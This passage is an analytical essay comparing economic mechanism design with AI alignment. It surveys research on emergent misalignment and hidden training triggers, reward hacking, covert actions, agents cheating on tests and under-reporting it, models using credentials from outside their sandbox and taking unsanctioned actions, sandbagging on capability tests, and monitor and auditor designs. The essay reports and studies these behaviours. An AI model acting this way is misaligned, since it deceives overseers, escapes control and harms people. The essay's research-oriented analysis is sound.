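The successful designers did not need to forecast the whole outcome. McMillan describes another example, a 2002 auction in which the British government paid companies to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The government gradually lowered the price it offered per tonne, and companies said how much they would cut at each price, until the total cost fell to the budget of about $350 million. Officials had predicted cuts of two million tonnes, based on what companies had told them, but the auction produced commitments of four million. The error did no harm because the auction's rules didn't depend on the forecast.

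Designers had to predict how people would behave under the rules. The FCC had to know that companies would bid actively and could assemble useful groups of licences. Roth and Peranson had to know that couples would rarely prevent a stable matching. These were conditional forecasts about a few properties of the outcome, and the designers tested them in laboratories and simulations. In California, the crucial forecast was what sellers would charge when their rivals alone could not meet demand.

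So designers predicted a few important properties under specific conditions and tested those predictions, instead of making an unconditional forecast of the whole system. Premise 3 is true, but only if "forecast" means just that unconditional kind.

McCabe explains that the tests are necessary because designers can choose the rules but not how people will interact under them. He recommends testing each part separately first, so that if the whole design fails, the fault must be in how the parts work together. Plott's results show that designers then have to test the combination too.

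### Conditions for success

Six conditions recur in the successful cases. The table compares two of those cases with California.

| Condition | Spectrum auctions | The Match | California electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers control the rules | Mostly, though politicians imposed instalment payments | Yes for the matching, no for interviews and pay | No, several bodies each controlled a part |
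| The scope is narrow | Yes, the sale of licences | Yes, first jobs for doctors | No, most of a state's power supply |
| Designers know what participants want | Yes, profit | Yes, the jobs and doctors they prefer | Yes, profit |
| Trials are cheap | Yes, mock auctions with students | Yes, simulations using old lists | Only in part, because real shortages are hard to reproduce |
| People can survive errors | Yes, the FCC could change the rules for the next auction | Mostly, the NRMP can change the procedure for the next year | No, errors led to blackouts and a bankruptcy |
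| Success is measurable | In part, because companies' values are secret | In part, because lists may not be honest | Yes, through prices and blackouts |

California knew what participants wanted and could measure success, so fully meeting those two conditions is not enough, though both still matter. In 2002, New Jersey ended a scheme for trading smog-forming emissions. For six years it had asked polluters to measure their own emissions while it cut back on inspections, and according to McMillan, cynics alleged that some had under-reported. The kidney exchanges, where hospitals decide which pairs take part, show that control of the rules matters too.

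The list comes from a handful of cases whose results were already known, so it deserves the same caution as a recession model fitted to the last four recessions. It is most useful for showing where a design depends on prediction. For example, if trials are expensive or an error would be disastrous, the designers need to be right about people's behaviour before they start. The conditions can also support one another. The FCC learned a lot from its early auctions, but it could learn that way only because a mistake in one auction did limited damage.

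## Predicting what an AI model will do, and correcting it without prediction

Economists are poor at forecasting aggregates such as national output, but they can often predict how bidders or job applicants will respond to a set of rules. AI developers, by contrast, can forecast some aggregates well, but a small change in training can affect a model's behaviour in ways they did not expect. This difference is a problem for premise 4, that alignment resembles institutional design in the ways that matter, because market designers depended on the kind of prediction that AI developers find hard.

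### What developers can forecast

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and a model's loss measures how badly it does this. The more computing power a developer uses in training, the lower the loss. The relationship is close to a power law, in which every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by about the same factor. Suppose a developer trains small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and their losses are 4, 3.6 and 3.24. Each tenfold increase has cut the loss by 10%, so

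loss = 4 × (computing power)^(−0.046),

and the developer can expect a loss of about 2.9 with 1,000 units and 2.6 with 10,000.

These "scaling laws" are conditional forecasts of the loss for a given amount of computing power. The developer controls that amount and can practise on small models first, and publishing the forecast doesn't change the result. Economists who forecast recessions have none of these advantages. But *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody has a good explanation of why scaling laws hold. Developers who rely on them are trusting a pattern that has fitted the past, as forecasters did with the yield curve.

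A model's loss says little about what the model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore measures the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long a skilled person takes over each task, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A simple curve of this type is

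chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time the person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. With a horizon of two hours, a model on this curve would complete 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour ones.

Time horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

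Some forecasters did well on this measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast from that January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She chose 24 hours as her central estimate, in case progress was speeding up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. With six weeks of the year left, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original estimate, though it had changed its tasks in the meantime.

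Even so, a modest disagreement about the doubling time makes a large difference within a year. Starting from five hours, a horizon that doubles every 196 days reaches 18 hours after a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 50. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. But a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

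METR's trend is closer to an unconditional forecast than a scaling law is, because it relates progress to calendar time. The trend would fail if AI companies sharply cut their spending or governments halted the largest training runs.

### Averages and individual tasks

Even a good forecast of a model's average performance doesn't predict whether it will succeed at a particular task. METR tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so knowing the horizon alone isn't enough to tell which group a new task belongs to.

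The type of work also matters. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

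*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap shows that a forecast for one kind of task can be badly wrong for another. It doesn't refute the trend, because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks.

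All these forecasts concern what models *can* do. Alignment depends on what they will do.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can make a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and in a programming version of Qwen, a Chinese model family.

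*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups from the original experiment. One group of models learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had requested that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect. One interpretation is that a model trained to slip insecure code to unsuspecting users becomes more like a malicious character in general.

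Other narrow training has had similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts. Harmless data can have this effect too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. In *Position* (2026), 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) from a model trained on aesthetic preferences were misaligned.

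These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the questions and on the cutoff researchers choose for calling an answer misaligned. In *Position*, for example, another AI model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, in eight models and with thirteen sets of training data, to make the comparison fairer. Susceptibility varied widely and had no clear relationship to a model's size, so scaling laws offer little help in forecasting it. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. The experiment included only one training run for each combination of model and training data, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

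Researchers now expect that narrow harmful training may cause wider harm. This is a useful pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, but it came after they had discovered the effect. A developer can't use it to work out which harmless-looking data will cause trouble, or how much. UK AISI similarly thinks that most explanations of how models fail in unfamiliar situations are "post-hoc stories" that could not have predicted the failures.

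### Estimating rare behaviour before release

A developer who knows which behaviour to worry about can try to estimate how often it will occur. Simple testing is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test with 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of revealing it. In public use, with a billion queries a day, the model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

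*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answers are partly random, so a query that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one the next time. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer, even if the model has not given one. They then measure how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest queries, and extrapolate.

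Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in a hundred has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in a thousand has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In powers of ten, these chances are 10^(−6) and 10^(−4), so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is as follows:

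| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer from the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, −log₁₀ *p* = 13.5 × *n*^(−0.176), where *p* is the chance for the riskiest of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues expect a power law of this form because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as floods. They fit the line using the ten riskiest queries in the test.

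They tested the method on attempts to get Anthropic's Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

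They also used multiple-choice questions to test for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They tried to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands of possible system prompts, the standing instructions that an application's developers usually give a model. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action. A model may also act differently when it has real tools than it does in a multiple-choice test.

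A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be good enough to decide whether a model needs more work before release. The method has two more serious limits. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but a popular model receives billions. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. People who want dangerous answers will change their queries when the old ones fail, much as people changed their expectations in Lucas's example.

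The method is therefore a conditional forecast and gives no design guarantee. The forecaster has to know how likely each type of query is, and a designer hopes to avoid needing that knowledge. The forecaster must also choose in advance which behaviour to forecast, and before 2025 few people would have thought to check whether a model that writes insecure code also praises Nazis.

### Estimating from the model itself

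The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster without having to see anything like one in a test. A researcher there describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC would calculate how the model is likely to behave from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it many times.

Dice illustrate the difference. If you throw ten dice, the chance that they all show six is one in 6^10, or about one in 60 million. You could throw them for years without seeing it, but you can calculate the chance if you know how dice work. The calculation assumes that the dice are independent. If someone has glued them into five pairs, so that both dice in a pair always show the same number, the true chance is one in 6^5, or one in 7,776, and your estimate is thousands of times too low.

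ARC has a method for simple networks whose weights are random and independent. It estimates their average output for random inputs more efficiently than running them on a sample of inputs would. Training, however, creates many dependencies between the weights. ARC hopes to watch the training process, note each piece of structure as it forms and correct the estimate accordingly. Developers could then train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was acceptably low.

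That would be much closer to a design guarantee than Jones and colleagues' method, because ARC refuses to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. But it is a long way off. On identifying structure, the researcher writes that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. The method would also need a precise mathematical definition of the behaviour to avoid.

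### Inoculation prompting

Developers have meanwhile adopted remedies because they worked in trials. One is inoculation prompting, in which a developer asks a model during training for the behaviour they do not want it to learn. Tan and colleagues added an instruction to every training example and removed it after training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained without the instruction learned to do both. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals.

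The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data, including the insecure code. Models trained on this data still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the examples are surprising, so an instruction that already accounts for the bad behaviour reduces the need to change the model as a whole. In one test, a similar instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour had no effect, as the explanation implies. In another, they taught a model to associate the name Bob with speaking Spanish. An instruction that depended on an invented association like this worked only after the model had learned the association. So the researchers had predicted part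 of the result, but they could not explain why telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" after the training could still make it misaligned in general, which they called mysterious.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on a larger scale. A late-2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward in ways the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers trained a model in a setting like the one Anthropic uses for its own products, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

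Dubiński and colleagues then investigated whether remedies of this kind remove the misalignment or only hide it. They also tested two simpler ones, which are to mix the bad data with ordinary data and to give the model more ordinary training afterwards. Each remedy worked on the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the questions to look a little like the training data, misaligned answers reappeared:

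| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7%, on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3%, when the answer had to fit a code template |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.4%, with the same template |
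| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1%, when the user mentioned preparing a class |

The last row is one of the control groups from the original experiment, which had seemed perfectly safe.

Inoculated models also had triggers, sometimes bizarre ones. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so almost every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had the same effect in a substantial share of cases. Results varied greatly even between models that differed only in the random choices made during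 training. With one harmless prompt about roleplaying, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

Anthropic's use of the method may be safer than these experiments suggest, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions that it had written itself. The inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) introduces a newer method that replaces the written instruction with a small temporary addition to the model and leaves fewer surprising triggers.

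### Covert actions and confessions

In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a user needs. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests but did not disappear. No theory had predicted how large the reduction would be. It is also hard to know how much of the reduction would carry over to ordinary use, partly because models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that such experiments cannot establish how common this behaviour is outside the laboratory, and recommends collecting real incidents.

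OpenAI has also trained models to confess. After its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it broke any rules. *Split Personality Training* (2026) states that OpenAI rewards honesty in this report separately from task performance, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Separating the reward for confessing from the reward for the task removes a penalty for honesty, just as a second-price auction does by not making winners pay their own bids. Suppose a model earns 1 point by cheating on a task and would lose it by confessing. Training then favours silence. If the model keeps that point either way and earns another for an honest confession, training favours cheating and then admitting it. The model still behaves badly, but the developers can see it. Here the designers had a reason to expect the result before they ran the trial.

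The opposite error, confessing to something that never happened, can make confessions much less useful. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 answers and confesses every time. If it also falsely confesses after 20% of the other 950 answers, only 50 of its 240 confessions are true. If it falsely confesses after only 2% of them, 50 of its 69 confessions are true.

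Newer models may also report problems more readily without being asked. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions programming tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents did not cheat, 87.2% of the final reports from versions released since July 2026 mentioned the conflict, compared with 54.6% for older versions. But after correcting for counting errors, the researchers estimated that only about half of the agents that cheated disclosed the conflict, compared with 83% of the others. Voluntary reports are therefore less complete when agents cheat, which is when developers most need them, and this is a reason to reward confessions separately.

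### Reaching outside the sandbox

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can use. Sandboxes sometimes have holes, and Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the results for a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the later Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

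This is a large reduction in a fault that had already caused harm. In British government tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But comparing two finished models does not show what caused the improvement, because the models differ in many ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes advances in coding, reasoning and vision.

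The 3.1% also doesn't mean that models nearly always stay inside their sandboxes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work.

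O'Rahilly and Kaviani then changed the deployment setup and left the model unchanged. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, checked its actions before they ran, and gave it a way to report holes. These measures reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. This is better evidence about causes than the comparison between Mythos versions, because they could apply each measure to the same model.

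### Design or repair?

Most of these remedies are repairs: researchers found a fault, tried a change and measured whether the fault became rarer. Repairs still count as design, since economists work this way too. The FCC made bidders choose their bids from a list only after companies had hidden messages in the last digits, and Roth redesigned the Match after it had run for decades.

The economists could usually say more about cases they had not tested than Tan and colleagues could. The proof for the second-price auction covers every combination of bidders' values. Roth and Peranson had no proof for couples, but they could explain why few doctors would be affected and check the explanation in simulated markets. Tan and colleagues had a partial explanation of inoculation prompting, and some of its predictions came true. But the range *T* for which the method worked was narrower than the standard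 tests suggested. Inoculation prompting is still worth using, but it isn't guaranteed to work, and nobody can list the exceptions because even the opposite of an instruction can act as a trigger.

Confession training is closer to design in the economists' sense, provided that models respond to the separate reward as intended. A secure sandbox is closer still because, like the rule for dividing the cake, it works without anyone knowing what the participant wants. A model cannot misuse a file it cannot reach. The sandbox fails when a model is capable enough to escape, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that models are getting better at this.

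Developers' skill at forecasting aggregates can help them decide how often to test a sandbox. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year. A developer who tests a sandbox once a year therefore relies on it to contain models far more capable than the one in the last test, and would do better to test it with every new model. The trend doesn't show whether a new model will try to get out, and models' tendencies may not change as smoothly as their abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

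## Training and deployment treated as mechanism design

A sandbox works regardless of what a model is inclined to do, but an agent that can't reach anything important is not much use. Developers therefore have to give models some freedom without knowing exactly how the models will use it. Bergemann and colleagues liken developers to auctioneers and ask which rewards and permissions a developer in this position should choose.

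In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had already suggested using mechanism design for this, with an example in which two AI agents divide a cake as Bob and Alice did. Bergemann and colleagues go further by asking what changes when the participants are AI agents instead of people.

### Agents that can hide ability but not fake it

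In an auction, a bidder only has to report a value, and the auctioneer carries out the outcome. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an AI agent whose aims and abilities are hidden makes a report, learns something about the task and then carries out the action itself. The rules must therefore make it worthwhile for the agent both to report honestly and to obey afterwards. Otherwise it might pretend to be weak to get generous permissions, then use them in a way that no weak agent could.

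A "report" here can be a test score, an answer in an interview or a record of behaviour during a trial period. An agent may misreport because it has worked out what a high score will lead to. Training can also produce misreporting without any planning, by favouring models whose results happen to lead to looser rules.

A model can deliberately do worse on a test than it is able to, but not better, so the designer has fewer lies to guard against. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds, which means the designer needs to consider only rules that make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice.

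### A spending limit

Suppose an AI agent decides what fraction of a budget to spend on each job. The right fraction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent can see it but the developer can't, and the agent prefers to spend 0.2 more than that. The loss from an error is its square, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

Without a limit, the agent overspends by 0.2 every time, a squared error of 0.04. The developer could instead fix spending at 0.5 for every job, but this ignores what the agent knows and raises the average squared error to 0.083. A cap of 0.8 is better than either, with an average of about 0.029. If the right amount is 0.3, the agent still spends 0.5. If it is 0.7, the cap makes the agent spend 0.8 instead of 0.9, which halves the error. If it is 1, the agent spends 0.2 too little.

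For an agent with bias *b* and a cap *a* that is larger than *b*, the average cost is

*ab*² + (1 − *a*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

If the bias is below 0.5, this is lowest when *a* = 1 − *b*, so a more biased agent should have a tighter cap. The table shows what happens if the developer chooses a cap for a bias of 0.2 but the bias is really 0.5.

| Rule | Average cost if the bias is 0.2 | Average cost if the bias is 0.5 |
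|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| Always spend 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The developer doesn't have to forecast what the agent will spend on any job, but does need a reliable bound on the agent's bias. If the bias is between 0 and 0.2, the cap keeps every error within 0.2, whatever the right amount turns out to be. The average of 0.029 does depend on all amounts being equally likely. The limit on error is a design guarantee, and its range *T* contains every possible job but only some possible agents. If the bias is 0.5, the developer would do better to ignore the agent and spend 0.5 every time.

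Uncertainty about the bias also increases the average loss. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average bias is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72 and the average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.044. Asking the agent which type it is doesn't help, because the biased type would claim to be unbiased. Bergemann and colleagues show that no set of options offered to the agent does better here than a single cap.

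They also find that alignment research and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, make each other more valuable. Developers can give a better-aligned model more freedom, and the more freedom it has, the more they gain from being sure of its aims.

### Testing before granting permissions

AI companies already test models before release and choose safeguards based on the results. This could give a model a reason to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an AI benefits from sandbagging only if a lower score leads to a looser limit. Whether the developer wants to set limits that way depends on how the AI's bias varies with its ability.

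Suppose there are two models. The weak one cannot manage spending above 0.7, while the strong one can handle the whole range. If the developer knew each model's ability and bias, the best limits would be as follows:

| | Weak model | Strong model | Does the strong model gain by failing the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model is less biased | Bias 0.4, limit 0.6 | Bias 0.1, limit 0.9 | No |
| Strong model is more biased | Bias 0.1, limit 0.7 | Bias 0.4, limit 0.6 | Yes, its limit rises to 0.7 |

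When the strong model is less biased, the developer can test both models and set the ideal limits. The weak model would gain from the limit of 0.9 but can't pass the test for it, so testing serves the developer as well as full knowledge would.

When the strong model is more biased, the ideal limits would give it more freedom if it failed the test. The developer can't give the weak model more freedom than the strong one, so the best policy is to give both the same limit, which is 0.7 if the two models are equally likely. The developer could set that limit without testing either model. If models of middling ability are the most biased, testing is only partly useful. The developer should give the middling models the same limit and loosen it for models that prove more capable.

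This result turns a question about one model's test score into a question about a whole population of models, which developers can't answer well. The comparison of eight models in the previous section found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to emergent misalignment, so it would be unwise to assume the favourable case. The company policies that Bergemann and colleagues quote also require stricter safeguards for more capable models, which is the pattern that rewards sandbagging. The companies may still be right to do this, because a real model with dangerous abilities can do much more harm than a weak one, whereas in the spending example a strong model's mistakes do no more harm than a weak model's.

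### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Developers sometimes use a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power the monitor should have if it can identify the strong agent's bias but not the right action, and has a bias of its own. Suppose the monitor is biased toward spending 0.1 too much. The table gives the developer's average loss under three arrangements.

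| What the monitor can do | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or fix spending at 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose the agent's limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls the rewards can make any agent spend the amount the monitor chooses, so the loss is always 0.1² = 0.01. This greatly reduces the loss if the agent is badly biased, but increases it if the agent would have spent the right amount anyway. The developer should therefore give the monitor more power when the agent is likely to be biased, and less when the monitor is likely to be biased.

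Bergemann and colleagues also construct a list of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from, under which the agent always takes the right action. The designer needs to know only a bound on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misdescribes the agent, the chosen rewards will sometimes lead the agent to an extreme action that the monitor dislikes even more than the developer's preferred one. The proof is elegant, but copying it directly would be dangerous because the monitor in the model never makes an honest mistake about the agent. A real monitor that made one could trigger the same extreme action.

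### Giving the auditor a reason to check

A monitor may also stop paying attention. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), using the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break the law by weighing the gain against the chance of being caught and the punishment. Agarwal and colleagues apply this idea to two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that either model thinks about its rewards.

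In their simplest model, ordinary training tempts the solver to give persuasive but wrong answers. In equilibrium,

share of answers that are aligned = (catch reward − audit cost) ÷ (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

share of answers audited = temptation ÷ reward gap,

where the reward gap is the difference between what the solver gets for an aligned answer and for a misaligned one that the auditor catches.

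Suppose the catch reward is 1, an audit costs 0.2, the false-alarm penalty is 0.6, the temptation is 0.3 and the reward gap is 1.5. Then 50% of answers are aligned and the auditor checks 20% of them. At these rates neither model gains by changing:

- A misaligned answer earns the solver an extra 0.3, but an audit costs it 1.5 one time in five, which is also 0.3 on average.
- An audit earns the auditor 0.5 × 1 for catches and loses it 0.5 × 0.6 for false alarms and 0.2 for the work, which comes to zero.

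If a developer tries to improve the solver by doubling the reward gap to 3, the share of answers audited falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of aligned answers stays at 50%. The larger gap deters the solver at first, so the auditor has less to catch and checks less often, until misaligned answers are as rewarding as they were before. To get more aligned answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising the catch reward from 1 to 2 increases the aligned share to 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or 69%.

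The developer's best outcome is for every answer to be aligned without any audits, but this can't be an equilibrium, because an unaudited solver will give misaligned answers when they earn more reward. Training also may not settle at the equilibrium given by the formula. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards during training to hold the models near a good state they would otherwise leave.

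To test this, the researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen model, a solver and an auditor, on programming problems. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test that the program should fail or accepted the program. The researchers valued a correct program at 1, a wrong one that the auditor caught at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an unnoticed wrong program at −1. They prepared eight sets of rewards. In each of 80 rounds, they trained both models with one set and measured the value of the results on other problems. An algorithm then chose the next set, favouring those that had done well while still trying others.

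The solver's "hallucination" rate, the share of its responses that were wrong programs, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, it ended at about 60%. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, the rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a version trained with a simple fixed reward for correctness.

Some of this improvement came from declining more often. On the separate benchmark, the solver was right more often when it tried, but solved fewer problems overall than the version with the simple fixed reward. Its results there were worse than the original model's by the researchers' own scale of values. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

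Agarwal and colleagues searched for rewards that worked, without needing to predict which ones would, much as Plott's team tried out auction rules on students. But the search depended on a computer being able to check the programs, and on mistakes being harmless. Developers will find this kind of search harder when nobody can tell whether an answer is good, or when one bad answer could be disastrous.

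### What rewards leave out

All these designs assume that the developer can say what a good outcome is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this is difficult by comparing rewards with contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a model for points in a boat-racing game, the model learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

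Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to rewards. People can't think of everything, working out every case takes too much effort, and people can't precisely measure or describe some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose developers can't specify the right reward for every possible prompt and answer.

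People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps. For example, buyers don't expect to pay for rotten peas, whatever the contract says. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in the same way. They also note that some gaps are deliberate. Two companies may leave a question open until they know more, just as developers may release a model and plan to revise its rewards later. Postponing the decision is sensible only if they can correct mistakes made in the meantime.

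The difficulty of specifying the goal limits what mechanism design can contribute to alignment. The FCC could state its main goal in a sentence, that licences should go to the companies that value them most. With an AI assistant, even the acceptable set *S* is hard to write down, and good incentives will not fix a goal that leaves out something important.

The UK AI Security Institute identifies another difficulty in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Carroll's proof in favour of paying a worker a fixed share of output assumes that the worker can't do severe harm.

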